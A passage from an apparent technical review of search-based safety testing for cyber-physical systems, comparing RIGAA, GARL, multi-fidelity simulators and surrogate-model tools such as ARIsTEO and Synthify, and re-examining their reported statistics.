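The statistics for severity look stronger than they are. For the Ant, the effect size is 0.164, on a scale from 0 for no difference to 1 for complete separation, and the p-value is 0.004. With ten runs in each group, an effect this small would give a p-value of about 0.5. A p-value of 0.004 would require around 200 observations in each group, so the calculation must have counted individual tests. Tests from the same run share ancestors, so they are not independent.

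In two hours of lane-keeping tests, RIGAA found an average of 25.7 failures, against 20.6 for AmbieGen and 14.0 for Frenetic, two tools that had won earlier competitions. The paper's conclusions report advantages of 23.6% over AmbieGen and 83.2% over Frenetic, though the printed averages give 24.6% for AmbieGen. AmbieGen is the team's own earlier tool and runs the same genetic search from a random start, so the five extra failures can be credited to the agent's tests. This difference has a p-value of 0.022 and an effect size of 0.515, which is consistent with a comparison of whole runs. Frenetic uses a different search, so the 83.2% advantage reflects much more than the agent's contribution. All three tools found about equally varied failures.

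### Varying the share of agent-made tests

Humeniuk and colleagues also varied how much of the first population came from the agent. They ran each setting 30 times with a population of 150. To save time, they scored the tests with a reward that is quick to compute instead of running them in the simulator. The 0% row below comes from their separate comparison with plain NSGA-II.

| Share from the agent | Maze: path length | Maze: diversity | Road: deviation | Road: diversity |
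|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 182.0 | 0.764 | 8.38 | 0.819 |
| 20% | 205.7 | 0.775 | 8.98 | 0.812 |
| 40% | 207.9 | 0.782 | 9.08 | 0.813 |
| 60% | 208.3 | 0.773 | 9.05 | 0.809 |
| 80% | 211.4 | 0.780 | 8.84 | 0.816 |
| 100% | 213.7 | 0.771 | 9.12 | 0.801 |

About three-quarters of the gain for mazes and four-fifths for roads comes from the first 20%, which is only 30 tests. They raise the average score by 13% for mazes and 7% for roads. Going from 20% to 100% adds another 4% for mazes and has no clear effect for roads. This makes sense because a genetic algorithm picks high-scoring tests as parents more often, and crossover spreads their columns through the population. Fewer than 30 tests might be enough, but the experiment included no share between 0% and 20%. Humeniuk and colleagues found no strong reason to prefer any share and settled on 40%.

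Diversity hardly changes as the agent supplies a larger share of the starting tests. For roads it is lowest at 100%, but none of the differences between the five shares is statistically significant. The agent's tests are less diverse than random ones, with a diversity of 0.94 against 0.98 for mazes and 0.84 against 0.96 for roads. But the genetic search reduces diversity much more than using the agent does. By the formula for D, two random mazes have one or two of their 40 walls in common, two agent-made mazes have four or five, and two mazes at the end of this search have about 15.

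These results may not carry over to the simulator. Each road search in this experiment had 65,000 evaluations, while two hours in BeamNG allow 180 to 720 runs at 10 to 40 seconds each. A shorter search has less time to make up for a poor start, so the share of starting tests supplied by the learner could matter more there. Humeniuk and colleagues tried only shares of 0% and 40% in the simulators.

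The scoring also favours the agent, because it was trained on the reward used for scoring. For mazes, the agent trained for 500,000 steps before the search began its 8,000 evaluations, while plain NSGA-II had only the 8,000 evaluations.

A fairer comparison would run an evolutionary search directly on the agent's reward, which takes little compute to calculate, and use the results as starting tests. In just over an hour, plain NSGA-II produced mazes with an average path length of 182, while the agent's mazes averaged 87 after 14 hours of training. For roads, the search reached 8.4 in about 45 minutes and the agent reached 4.6 after seven hours. The search results might still make worse starting tests, because the mazes would be less varied than the agent's and a road that is extreme for the simple car model may be ordinary in BeamNG. AmbieGen can use a simplified model to guide its search,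 but Humeniuk and colleagues used the version guided by the simulator. The extra failures therefore show the value of knowing roughly which roads are difficult, but not whether reinforcement learning was the best way to use that knowledge.

### When training pays for itself

The two-hour budget excludes training, which took about 14 hours for the maze agent and seven for the road agent. Humeniuk and colleagues treat training as one-time setup and don't report how many searches it takes to recover that time, but the failure counts allow an estimate for roads. AmbieGen found 10.3 failures an hour. At that rate, it would need about 30 more minutes to match RIGAA's 25.7 failures, so the agent saves about half an hour per search and the seven hours of training are recovered on the 15th search. If AmbieGen finds failures faster late in a search than early on, the agent saves less time per search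 and it takes more searches to recover the training time.

Fifteen searches are not many for a team that tests every new version of its software. The low-compute reward does not involve the system under test, so the agent needs no retraining when the software changes. Training also leaves the simulator free for other work. The paper reports no failure counts for the Ant, so the same estimate can't be made there, but 14 hours is the length of seven searches.

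### Knowledge in a reward

The falsifier for cruise control found a dangerous scenario by solving its equations, whereas RIGAA uses its equations for the car only to score roads that the reinforcement learner has already built. These equations do not produce the worst road or predict how far the real driving agent will leave its lane. The method is easier to apply because an engineer needs only a rough measure of difficulty, but someone has to know beforehand what makes a test difficult. If the measure is wrong, the learner gets no correction from the simulator.

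The measure works better in the road case study than in the maze one. In the simulator, the effect sizes imply that a road picked at random from the agent's was more severe than a randomly generated one about 87% of the time. For mazes the figure was only 62%, even though the agent's mazes had scored far better than random ones on the low-compute reward. This is likely because the road reward includes a moving car, while the maze reward leaves out the robot. Neither reward would help much in finding failures unrelated to sharp bends, such as errors in interpreting a shadow in a camera image.

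*SBFT Tool Competition 2023* (Biagiola, Peltomäki and colleagues, 2023) reports an independent competition that gave six tools, including RIGAA, three hours each to make two driving agents leave their lanes. RIGAA came second on both agents. It caused an average of 30.3 failures of BeamNG's own agent and 4.2 of DAVE-2, a neural network that steers from camera images. The winner, CRAG, averaged 43.3 and 6.0. CRAG works through combinations of road lengths and curvatures and has no learning agent. It also covered more kinds of failure, which the organisers measured by the shape of the road and the way the car drove.

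### Learning during the run

Later hybrids use the agent differently. *GARL* (Liang, Deng and colleagues, 2023) tests drones that land on a printed marker. A genetic search chooses the weather, the marker's position and the starting points of people, dogs and birds. During the landing, a trained agent moves these obstacles every half second to hide the marker or hit the drone. The agent trained beforehand for about 12 hours in a simplified scene with one obstacle and a fixed marker.

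Liang and colleagues tested each part without the other on two maps, a basketball court and a lawn. They ran 400 tests with each version and averaged the results over three repetitions.

| Version | Tests with a violation: court / lawn | Tests to find ten violations: court / lawn | Map covered by failing flights: court / lawn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 9.4% / 8.5% | 205 / 112 | 3.5% / 4.9% |
| Genetic search alone | 14.3% / 9.2% | 73 / 113 | 4.9% / 8.4% |
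| Agent with random scenes | 14.2% / 13.5% | 67 / 108 | 8.4% / 8.4% |
| Both | 20.6% / 17.1% | 42 / 76 | 11.2% / 11.9% |

Combining the agent and the genetic search works better than using either alone on both maps. The two contribute about equally on the court, and the agent contributes more on the lawn. The genetic search alone also used a simpler mutation rule, which may explain part of its shortfall. The agent's contribution is clearer in the kinds of failure found, since only the two versions with the trained agent found collisions with moving obstacles and crashes of the path-planning software.

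The paper's headline gain of up to 18.35% is in percentage points over the weakest competing method, which did worse than random testing. Over the best competing method on each map, the gain is 6.4 points on the court and 3.6 on the lawn. The method made up for its training time sooner than RIGAA did. At the rate it finds violations, the genetic search alone would need about four more hours on the court and eight more on the lawn to find as many as the full method. One campaign on each map therefore saves about as much time as the 12 hours spent on training.

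GARL supports combining genetic search with reinforcement learning, but it does not test RIGAA's use of learned starting tests. *Reinforcement Learning for Online Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (Giamattei, Biagiola and colleagues, 2024) gives evidence against another hybrid, in which an agent changes the driving environment step by step during the run and a search with many goals steers it towards requirements that the car has not yet violated. The original experiment had reported a clear advantage over random testing, but the advantage disappeared when Giamattei and colleagues repeated the experiment and removed a confounding factor in how it measured collisions. They suspected that parts of the reward gave the agent useless or conflicting feedback, and that its learning algorithm lost information by dividing continuous measurements into discrete categories, so they rebuilt the agent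 to address both problems.

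## Searching a cheap simulator before an expensive one

RIGAA's learner trained on a quick-to-compute score and never ran the full simulator, so any error in that score carried over into its tests. A team with two simulators of different accuracy can run the same test on both and compare the results. Engineers call a simulator's accuracy its fidelity, and a multi-fidelity method chooses which simulator to run next.

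A test may fail on a low-fidelity simulator but pass on the full one, which makes it a spurious counterexample, or it may pass on the low-fidelity simulator but fail on the full one. Rerunning a failed test on the full simulator exposes a spurious counterexample. Missed failures are worse, because testers rarely rerun a test that has passed.

### When a cheap run pays for itself

Suppose a full run takes 25 seconds and a cheap run takes half a second, 1/50 of the price. A tester runs 50 random tests on the cheap simulator, then reruns the one with the lowest robustness on the full simulator. Each round takes as long as two full runs. More generally, with n cheap runs per round at relative price c, this screening beats random testing only if

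q/p > 1 + nc,

where p is the chance that a random test fails on the full simulator and q is the chance that the top-ranked test does. Here q has to be more than twice p.

Let a be the share of rounds in which the two simulators agree on the worst test, and suppose that in all other rounds the choice is no better than random. Then

q = a[1 − (1 − p)⁵⁰] + (1 − a)p.

If 1% of tests fail, random testing needs 100 full runs per counterexample. Screening cuts this to the equivalent of about five if the simulators always agree, and it uses less computation than random testing as long as they agree in more than 2.6% of rounds. If 30% of tests fail, they must agree in more than 43% of rounds for screening to save computation. At 30% agreement, screening needs the equivalent of 3.9 full runs per counterexample, compared with 3.3 for random testing.

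When the two simulators disagree, choosing tests with the cheap one can also be worse than choosing them at random. If the cheap simulator keeps giving its lowest robustness to a kind of test that is safe on the full one, every confirming run will fail to find a failure. Some cheap driving simulators are also only 1.8 to 4 times faster than their full counterparts, so ten cheap runs and one full run take as long as 3.5 to 6.6 full runs.

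### Passing knowledge up and down

Early methods passed information only from the less accurate simulator to the more accurate one. Koren, Nassar and Kochenderfer (2021), in *Finding Failures in High-Fidelity Simulation using Adaptive Stress Testing*, trained a reinforcement learner to make a simulated car hit a pedestrian in a simulator that needed less computation, then adapted the failure to a more accurate one. Training in the accurate simulator began near the end of the failing run, where the learner needed only a few more steps to reach the collision. The starting point moved earlier in the run whenever the learner found a failure. It could also move without one, but after five such moves in a row the program rejected the original failure as spurious.

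Across four kinds of simulator difference, this method needed between 4.7% and 44% as many accurate simulation steps as learning from scratch. When the cheap simulator left out the software that tracks the pedestrian, the learner ran 112,000 steps in the cheap simulator to save 26,200 accurate ones, so this saved computation overall only if a cheap step took less than 23% of the computation of an accurate one. Starting from the already trained policy saved more, but in other trials that policy sometimes found no failures.

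Beard and Baheri (2022), in *Black-Box Safety Validation of Autonomous Systems*, also passed information back down. Their learner moves around a 4 × 4 grid and tries to block or hit the system under test, which always takes the nearest open step towards its goal. The accurate grid has puddles, where a move succeeds only 20% of the time, and the cheap grid ignores their effect. The learner counts how often it has tried each action in each state, and treats the result as known once it has enough samples. The search works as follows:

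1. It starts on the cheap grid with optimistic reward estimates, which make untried actions attractive.
2. The learner takes the action that its current plan rates highest and updates its estimates. It makes a new plan whenever an action's result becomes known.
3. After ten known actions in a row, the search moves to the accurate grid.
4. After five unknown actions in a row, it returns to the cheap grid if the next action is unknown there too. The planner copies down whatever it has learned reliably on the accurate grid.
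5. Once every action in a run is known, the learner would keep repeating that run. The program finds the step where the best action has the largest lead over the second best, and lowers its reward by a fixed amount.
6. At the end, the program discards failures that cannot happen on the accurate grid.

Beard and Baheri ran 25 Monte Carlo trials from random starting positions, with up to 1,000 iterations each. Early in the search, the two-grid learner found up to six times as many failures per sample as a learner using only the accurate grid. After convergence, the two learners performed about equally.

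Setting the reward reduction in step 5 to zero removes the knowledge term, which penalizes familiar runs. On the accurate grid alone, the search without this penalty stopped exploring once it converged, while the search with the largest reduction found about 15% more failures. With two grids, small reductions made little difference, and the largest again led to up to 15% more failures. Even without the penalty, the search uses sample counts to decide when to switch grids, so this ablation doesn't measure the full value of tracking knowledge.

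The check on whether the grids are similar enough was also very loose. It allowed their estimates of future reward to differ by up to 1,250. The largest single reward was 50, and with a discount factor of 0.95, even an endless series of such rewards would be worth only 1,000. Two positions on a 4 × 4 grid give just 256 states, and the method does not handle continuous states.

### Weighing information against cost

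Bayesian optimisation can handle continuous inputs. It fits a Gaussian process to the robustness values found so far, then uses the predictions and their uncertainty to choose the next test. Shahrooei, Kochenderfer and Baheri (2024), in *Optimizing Falsification for Learning-Based Control Systems*, linked simulators of increasing accuracy by

ρᵢ(e) = ηᵢρᵢ₋₁(e) + gᵢ(e),

where e is a test, ρᵢ its robustness on simulator i, ηᵢ a constant and gᵢ a second Gaussian process for the remaining gap. Suppose η is 0.9, a cheap run gives a robustness of 2 and the estimated gap is −2.1. The predicted robustness on the next simulator is −0.3, so the test is worth trying there. If the uncertainty before the cheap run has variance 4 and the gap has variance 1, the prediction starts with a variance of 0.9² × 4 + 1 = 4.24. A noise-free cheap run reduces this to 1, and more cheap runs cannot reduce it any further.

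To choose the next run, the program maximises

αᵢ(e)/λᵢ,

where αᵢ(e) is the expected information about which test has the lowest robustness, and λᵢ is the cost of simulator i. If a full run costs 20 units and should provide 1 bit of information, it scores 0.05. A cheap run that costs 1 unit and should provide 0.1 bits scores 0.1, so it goes first. Once another cheap run would add only 0.03 bits, the full simulator is the better choice.

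Shahrooei and colleagues calculated the cost ratio between two simulators by multiplying the ratio of their running times by the similarity of their trajectories. An inaccurate simulator is therefore assigned a higher cost than it would be from running time alone. They tested trained controllers in five small environments, with two or three levels of simulator accuracy, and compared the cost per confirmed counterexample with that of Bayesian optimisation on the full simulator alone.

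| Environment | Cost of a full run relative to the cheapest | Share of full runs with two levels | Saving with two levels | Saving with three levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balancing a pole on a cart | 20.8 | 23.3% | 32.4% | 49.5% |
| Landing on the moon | 4.5 | 27.2% | 65% | 69% |
| Highway driving | 14.5 | 10.6% | 26% | 18% |
| Merging traffic | 2.6 | 8.3% | 2.7% | 58% |
| Roundabout | 27.2 | 12.6% | 70% | 61% |

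The reported savings for merging traffic are probably reversed. The three-level search ran half its tests on the full simulator and another 31% on one that needed almost as much compute, so its average test used 83% as much compute as a full-simulator test. To save 58%, it would have needed to find twice as many counterexamples per test as the full-simulator search, but that search found more.

Highway driving shows the effect of poor agreement between the simulators. The average run in the two-level search used only 17% of the computation of a full run, which would have saved 83% if the runs had been as productive as full runs, but the actual saving was 26%. If the reported figures cover only the search, the two-level search found fewer than a quarter as many confirmed counterexamples per run as the full search.

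The other two baselines, TuRBO-1 and πBO, also used only the full simulator. TuRBO-1 searches a region around the best test so far and resizes it as the search succeeds or fails. πBO favours places where an expert expects failures. The multi-fidelity searches used less computation per counterexample than both, except on the highway, where TuRBO-1 used less than the three-level version. But with 200 runs each, TuRBO-1 found the most counterexamples in three of the five environments.

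A Gaussian process can fail when a test has many parameters. In the 2026 conference paper *Multi-Fidelity Bayesian Optimization for Simulation Based Autonomous Driving Systems Testing*, Osikowicz, McMinn and colleagues described each driving scenario by 461 numbers. Their Gaussian process predicted worse than a constant would, so they used a random forest, which averages many decision trees. Their simulator could update the scene 10, 20, 30 or 60 times a second, with computation proportional to the rate. For 92.5% of scenarios, the driving score barely changed with the rate. The multi-fidelity search, which used several rates, was 16.8% more efficient over the whole computing budget than the same search at 60 updates a second. It led early, but the final results did not differ significantly.

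In *Rate-Informed Discovery via Bayesian Adaptive Multifidelity Sampling*, Sinha, Nikdel and colleagues (2024) at the autonomous driving company Waymo measured the benefit of adding shorter evaluations separately from the benefit of choosing tests well. They searched 44,911 recorded driving segments for the 1% most prone to near-accidents. They simulated a segment 32 times in a full evaluation and five times in a shorter one. After an initial search equivalent to 50 full evaluations, each method used its predictions to select about 2,250 segments for full evaluation.

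| Share of near-accident segments found | Full evaluations only | Both levels |
|---|---|---|
| Initial tests chosen at random | 36.8% | 46.0% |
| Initial tests chosen for information | 38.8% | 51.1% |

Adding the faster level gains 9 to 12 percentage points, and choosing tests for the information they provide gains 2 to 5. The conditions suit the faster level unusually well because it runs the same simulator with fewer repetitions, so its errors come mainly from chance. A simulator that leaves out puddles, for example, would be wrong about them every time.

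### A model reduced to one requirement

Engineers can also build a low-compute simulator for a single requirement. *Property-Guided Cyber-Physical Reduction and Surrogation for Safety Analysis in Robotic Vehicles* studies a drone that must open its parachute within a set time if its battery runs low in flight. Faulty software blocks the parachute when the drone is outside a permitted altitude range, such as 60 to 80 m.

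The reduced model keeps only two of the drone's flight modes, normal navigation and parachute descent, and only two physical variables, battery level and altitude. For larger physical models, the proposed method solves the equations for a component's internal variables, leaving only the variables through which the component interacts with others.

A search found 80 violations in 200 runs of a reduced model, each taking under half a second. After the fault was repaired, another 200 runs found none. A full simulation takes 24.7 seconds, so the first 200 runs would have taken 82 minutes instead of less than two. Building the reduced model would have cancelled that saving if it took more than about 80 minutes, but the study doesn't report the engineering time. According to the study, covering other vehicles and requirements would take substantial work.

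The full simulation reproduced the failure to open the parachute, but the study does not report rerunning all 80 violations there, which would have taken only 33 minutes. The engineers also knew about the fault beforehand and deliberately kept the rule that caused it. The experiment therefore shows that a reduced model can reproduce a known fault quickly, but not that the method would keep the right parts of the software when the fault is unknown.

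### Predicting when driving simulators agree

Newer work applies multi-fidelity search to detailed driving simulators. In *SAVME*, Schlichting, Boord and colleagues (2023) learned how far they could lower 16 accuracy settings in a simulator with cameras and laser sensors. During training, their program ran each scenario at both full and reduced settings. It favoured reduced settings that gave the same result as full settings within a time limit, and it also learned which scenarios tended to fail. Learning both the settings and the scenarios cut the average time to find a failure by a factor of up to 18. The search overtook full simulation alone before training ended, even though it ran every scenario twice.

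*SimFusion* (Sorokin, Dinler and colleagues, 2026) tested two driving systems that also run on real research vehicles, Autoware Mini and FrenetiX. Each system was tested on a detailed simulator and a simpler one without realistic sensors. A classifier trained on paired runs predicts whether the two simulators will give the same verdict on a scenario. A genetic search runs the scenario on the simpler simulator if the classifier's confidence that they will agree exceeds 0.8, and on the detailed one otherwise. The surrogate in the comparison below predicts test scores from earlier runs on the detailed simulator.

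| Confirmed failures per search, average of six | Cheap only | Full only | Surrogate | SimFusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autoware: pedestrian crossing, 3 hours | 16.7 | 76.2 | 164.0 | 246.8 |
| Autoware: car cutting in, 2.5 hours | 0 | 128.7 | 87.7 | 177.3 |
| FrenetiX: highway lane change, 6 hours | 6.2 | 16.2 | 36.5 | 43.8 |

SimFusion also found failures in 88% to 100% of the groups that Sorokin and colleagues identified by clustering, compared with 60% to 83% for full simulation alone. Their ablation suggests that most of the gains come from using two simulators, although they credit the classifier. SimFusion found only 17% more failures than a random choice of simulator for Autoware, and 22% more for FrenetiX. Random choice must therefore have found about 36 FrenetiX failures per search, so it accounts for about 70% of the improvement over full simulation alone. The share for Autoware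 is similar.

In the cut-in scenario, SimFusion found 38% more failures than the full-only search despite running slightly fewer tests (305 against 320), so faster runs do not explain the whole improvement either. A plausible reason is that the cheap simulator's scores led the search to different scenarios.

The pairs of simulators gave the same result on 78.5% of scenarios for Autoware and 62.3% for FrenetiX, but almost all of these were passes. Both simulators reported a failure in only 1.7% of scenarios. Among scenarios that failed on at least one simulator, they agreed on about 4% for one driving system and 7% for the other. The printed error rates imply that if the simpler simulator had passed every scenario, it would have agreed with the full simulator more often than it did.

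The cheap simulators both missed failures and reported false ones. Sorokin and colleagues write that missed failures were more common, although the same error rates imply the opposite. Of a sample of scenarios that had passed on the cheap simulator, 20% failed on the full one in the pedestrian case and 16% in the FrenetiX case. The six pedestrian searches found 1,481 failures and, at the 20% rate, missed up to about 200 more.

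Collecting the paired runs for the classifier took 7.4 hours. Spreading that time over the six pedestrian searches raises the average time per failure from 44 to 62 seconds. A team that ran only one search would average 152 seconds per failure, slightly more than the 142 seconds for full simulation alone. With two searches, the average would fall to 98 seconds.

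## Searching a learned copy of a slow simulator

Multi-fidelity methods need a second simulator, which many teams do not have. A team without one can instead search a surrogate fitted to a few slow runs. *Approximation-Refinement Testing of Compute-Intensive Cyber-Physical Models* (Menghi, Nejati and colleagues, 2019) presents ARIsTEO, a tool that does this for models that take hours per run.

The main case was a satellite model from the company LuxSpace. It takes the temperatures of four components as input and calculates the satellite's orientation over 24 hours, which must stay within 2 degrees of a target. One simulation takes about 84 minutes.

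### The approximation and refinement loop

ARIsTEO works as follows:

1. It runs the system under test once and records the inputs and outputs.
2. It fits equations to the recording by system identification, a family of methods for modelling a system from its measured signals. The user chooses the form of the equations beforehand.
3. S-TaLiRo, an existing falsification tool, searches these equations for a violation, with a budget of 100 or 1,000 surrogate runs.
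4. ARIsTEO runs the resulting input on the system under test, and stops if the violation is real.
5. If the violation is spurious, ARIsTEO adds the new recording to its data, refits the equations and returns to step 3.

A single satellite run provides about 2.8 million data points, because the program samples the signals every 0.03 seconds. But they all come from one set of input signals, so they may cover little of what the satellite can do.

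One of the simplest surrogates is the ARX model, which predicts the next output as a weighted sum of past outputs and inputs. The version that ARIsTEO uses in ARCH-COMP is

y(t) = a₁y(t−1) + a₂y(t−2) + b₁u(t−2) + b₂u(t−3) + e(t),

where y is the output, u the input and e the error. Fitting means choosing the four weights that make the squared errors as small as possible.

An even smaller model, y(t) = ay(t−1) + bu(t−1), shows what refitting does. Here y is a vehicle's speed and u is its throttle. Suppose the real vehicle follows this equation with a = 0.9 and b = 10, except that throttle above 0.6 has no further effect. The speed must stay below 20 for three steps. The first run uses half throttle and produces speeds of 5, 9.5 and 13.55. Because the throttle stays below 0.6, fitting the model to this run recovers a and b exactly. The surrogate then predicts a speed of 27.1 at full throttle,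 but the real vehicle reaches only 16.3. Refitting to both runs gives a ≈ 0.98 and b ≈ 6.3.

| Speed after three steps | Real vehicle | First fit | After refitting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half throttle | 13.6 | 13.6 | 9.2 |
| Full throttle | 16.3 | 27.1 | 18.4 |

The spurious violation is gone, but the surrogate now mispredicts half throttle, which it had previously predicted perfectly. No single pair of weights fits the vehicle both below and above the throttle limit. The loop also corrects only false alarms, because ARIsTEO never runs the simulator on an input that the surrogate predicts is safe.

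### Results on public models and the satellite

Menghi and colleagues first compared 35 forms of surrogate on five fast public models, which took 17,500 searches and about 15 days on a computing cluster. They chose a form that found violations in 46.4% of searches over one that found them in 52.4% but needed more runs of the original models. The simulation counts leave out this work, and the selection used the same five models as the main comparison, which gives ARIsTEO some advantage.

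The team compared ARIsTEO with S-TaLiRo searching the real model directly. Repeating all the experiments on the satellite model would have taken about 50 years, so the team ran them on the public models and estimated how long the same number of steps would take on the satellite model. On the satellite model, each ARIsTEO round after the first took 9,865 seconds, and a direct S-TaLiRo run took 8,336. Fitting and searching the surrogate therefore added about 25 minutes per round. By this estimate, 15 rounds of ARIsTEO take about as long as 19 direct runs. The table gives the share of 100 searches that found a violation.

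| Model | ARIsTEO, 5 rounds | S-TaLiRo, 7 runs | ARIsTEO, 15 rounds | S-TaLiRo, 19 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic transmission | 85% | 7% | 100% | 13% |
| Fuel controller | 100% | 77% | 100% | 95% |
| Health-care model | 33% | 4% | 13% | 21% |
| Smart home 1 | 0% | 5% | 9% | 8% |
| Smart home 2 | 5% | 2% | 7% | 10% |

Over all six budgets tested, ARIsTEO succeeded in about 48% of searches and S-TaLiRo in 24%. The paper reports this as 24% more violations, but that is the difference in percentage points, and ARIsTEO found about twice as many. But the transmission alone accounts for almost three-quarters of the gap, and the surrogate made no clear difference on the two smart-home models. Menghi and colleagues suggest that these were harder to copy because they have more outputs and shorter simulations. ARIsTEO's last health-care figure is probably an error, because its success rate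 was 40% with 13 rounds and two extra rounds should not reduce this to 13%.

The paper also reports that ARIsTEO took an average of 19 hours to find violations and S-TaLiRo took 25, which is a saving of 24%. The paper gives the saving as 31%, but that is how much longer S-TaLiRo took.

The team tested three requirements on the satellite simulator, each with two sets of input ranges. For each of the six combinations, ARIsTEO found a violation in its first round, after about four hours and roughly two simulator runs. S-TaLiRo was given the same four hours per attempt on the two strictest requirements and found no violation in eight attempts, though each attempt had time for only two or three runs. This is good evidence that one run can produce a useful surrogate, but not that refining the surrogate helps, because ARIsTEO never had to refit it.

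### Two replications

Surrogates can do several jobs in a search. Some of the same researchers reviewed 14 papers, including four of their own, in *Reflections on Surrogate-Assisted Search-Based Testing* (Nejati, Sorokin and colleagues, 2023). In eight of the papers, the surrogate calculates a test's score in place of the simulator. In three others it directs the search to promising regions, and in the remaining three, including ARIsTEO, it selects individual tests. Four of the 14 methods use several surrogates at once and return to the real system when the surrogates' predictions disagree, which gives some protection against missed failures.

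Six of the papers use a surrogate that copies the system's output signals, as ARIsTEO does, and then calculate the score from those signals with the usual formula. The other eight use a surrogate that predicts the score directly, which adds another source of error.

One of the review's two replications repeats a driver-assistance study on a different system. The method, NSGAII-DT, trains a decision tree to find the regions of the input space with the most severe failures, and the genetic algorithm NSGA-II then searches inside those regions. All tests run on the full simulator, so any gain comes from choosing better tests. The original study spent 24 hours testing emergency braking for a pedestrian. The replication spent five hours testing automated parking, with a pedestrian stepping out from behind a parked car.

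| Distinct failures found | NSGA-II alone | With the decision tree | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original: emergency braking | 411 | 731 | 1.8 |
| Replication: automated parking | 639 | 1,733 | 2.7 |

The larger number of failures was confirmed, but two failures counted as distinct even if they differed in only one input value. A search that concentrates on small regions can therefore count many near-copies as separate failures. Nejati and colleagues acknowledge that moving a pedestrian slightly may produce essentially the same failure.

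The gains in quality were less consistent. Hypervolume measures how far the best tests extend towards the worst possible scores. The decision tree gave an early lead on this measure in both studies, but in the replication the lead was gone after five hours. The original study also found that the best tests found with the tree were more evenly spread, but the replication did not. Nejati and colleagues now consider the spread measure misleading for this comparison because the two searches keep different numbers of tests.

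The second replication follows ARIsTEO through ARCH-COMP from 2020 to 2022, with the same ARX surrogate each year. Most results were consistent, but several perfect early scores came from mistakes in the setup:

- For a magnet controller, a typing error shortened the period covered by the requirement from 37 seconds to 18. With free inputs, the success rate was 50 out of 50 before the correction and 1 out of 10 after it.
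- In a requirement on a line of cars, the team had subtracted two positions in the wrong order. Every search succeeded on its first run, and after the correction none succeeded.
- For one fuel-controller requirement, the searches used the wrong throttle range. The success rate fell from 50 out of 50 to 0 out of 10.

These errors came from the test setup and would have produced misleading results with any falsifier. The study did not rerun S-TaLiRo with the same budget, so it does not test whether ARIsTEO's original advantage still holds.

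### Replacing only the controller

A surrogate can also copy just the part of a system that takes the most computation. Shi, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Safety Violations of AI-Enabled Control Systems*, tested eight simulated systems with neural network controllers, including a car, a quadcopter and lines of cars. Their tool, Synthify, replaces the network with a short linear program and keeps the original equations for the vehicle. For the car, the program is

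steering = 0.207η − 0.313d − 0.272,

where η is the car's angle to the road and d its distance from the centreline.

Synthify finds these numbers by repeatedly trying 50 random variations and moving towards the ones whose output is closest to the network's. It then searches the simplified system by simulated annealing, which makes random changes to an input and sometimes accepts a worse one to escape a local minimum. Synthify checks any violation with the real network, and adjusts the program slightly if the violation is spurious.

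Synthify also splits each requirement into parts. For the car, the four parts are the left and right limits on the angle and the left and right limits on the distance. Each search targets one part, which Synthify chooses at random nine times in ten. Otherwise, it chooses the part with the lowest robustness so far.

Synthify found an average of 330 violations per system in ten minutes, while PSY-TaLiRo, the Python version of S-TaLiRo, found 42. On the five systems where PSY-TaLiRo found any, Synthify took an average of 2.6 seconds to find a violation and PSY-TaLiRo took 33.2. Most of this difference in time comes from one system, a line of four cars. Without it, the averages are about 3 and 9 seconds.

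The main results and the ablation together separate the linear program from the splitting of requirements:

| Version | Searches that succeeded | Parts of the requirement violated |
|---|---|---|
| Network, whole requirement (PSY-TaLiRo) | 54.5% | 35.3% |
| Network, one part at a time | 51.7% | 53.1% |
| Linear program, whole requirement | 100% | 46.0% |
| Linear program, one part at a time (Synthify) | 100% | 83.9% |

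The higher success rate comes entirely from the linear program. The linear program alone raises coverage by 11 percentage points and splitting alone raises it by 18, but together they raise it by 49.

Speed does not explain Synthify's higher success rate, because the rate is measured over a fixed number of searches, not a fixed time. On three systems, Synthify succeeded in every search and PSY-TaLiRo in none. The reason may be that a cruder controller lets the system drift closer to its limits, which gives the search a clearer direction, but Shi and colleagues do not test this. They also do not try random inputs on the linear program, so the contribution of simulated annealing is unknown. Similarly, the ARIsTEO experiments do not compare S-TaLiRo's search of the surrogate with random tests of it.

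Without refinement, Synthify's success rate fell from 100% to 87.5%, and coverage fell by 12.5 percentage points. Both drops are consistent with one of the eight systems going from complete success to complete failure, so refinement may have been essential for that system and unnecessary for the rest.

The linear programs' outputs differed from the network's by an average of 19% of the output range, but larger errors did not always lead to more spurious violations. The program for an oscillator was off by 40% and produced none, while the quadcopter's was off by 10% and produced 6.3 per 50 searches. A surrogate can be wrong in most situations and still be useful if it fails on the same inputs as the real system.

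Replacing the controller helps only if the controller takes most of the computation. In the car example it took 79% of PSY-TaLiRo's running time, so removing it could make the search at most 4.7 times faster. The measured speedup from replacing it was threefold. A linear controller would speed up a model like the satellite only slightly if simulating the physics takes most of the time. Shi and colleagues also expect difficulty with controllers that take camera images, because these have a very large number of inputs and the linear program would need a weight for each one.

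### When plain search does better

Simple surrogates model sudden changes in behaviour poorly. An ARX model uses the same weights in every gear, although a real car responds differently to the throttle in each. This may be why ARIsTEO can do worse than random testing on some transmission requirements. Khandait and colleagues report that in the 2026 competition, ARIsTEO violated AT6b in four of ten attempts with fixed inputs, while random testing did so in all ten.

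Signals that take only whole-number values cause a related problem. A linear surrogate can predict a gear of 2.6, and a small error can then change whether the car appears to shift gear.

The surrogate's accuracy also depends on the first run. Suppose the vehicle in the earlier example had been cruising at a steady speed of 50 with half throttle. The correct weights, 0.9 and 10, fit this run perfectly, but so do 1 and 0, which describe a vehicle whose throttle has no effect. Searching a surrogate with those weights would not reveal which throttle settings are dangerous. Several varied first runs would prevent this, though each one takes another 84 minutes for the satellite.

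More flexible surrogates can represent sudden changes but need much more data. Kundu, Gon and Ray (2025), in *Data-Driven Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems*, trained neural networks to copy whole systems. For the transmission, they spent 21 minutes generating 10 million data points and four hours training the network. They also chose the size of each network by trial and error, based on how many violations it helped find, which added to the setup work.

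The training data can also leave out failures. Some systems may switch mode at any moment within a permitted period, but the data generator always made them switch at the first opportunity. A network trained on these runs is unlikely to reveal a failure that depends on a late switch. When a counterexample turns out to be spurious, the program excludes that exact input from later searches but does not retrain the network, so the next proposal can be almost identical.

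Kundu and colleagues propose a decision tree as an alternative that takes less computation. The tree predicts robustness from the inputs through a series of yes-or-no conditions, such as whether a starting value is below 4.18. The program finds the conditions that lead to the lowest predictions and runs random tests on the real system with inputs that meet them. If it needs more counterexamples, it retrains the tree on the results. A tree can represent an abrupt change in robustness as a boundary between two regions of inputs, and the random tests can find failures that the tree does not predict.

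## Solving for violations on a learned model of the dynamics

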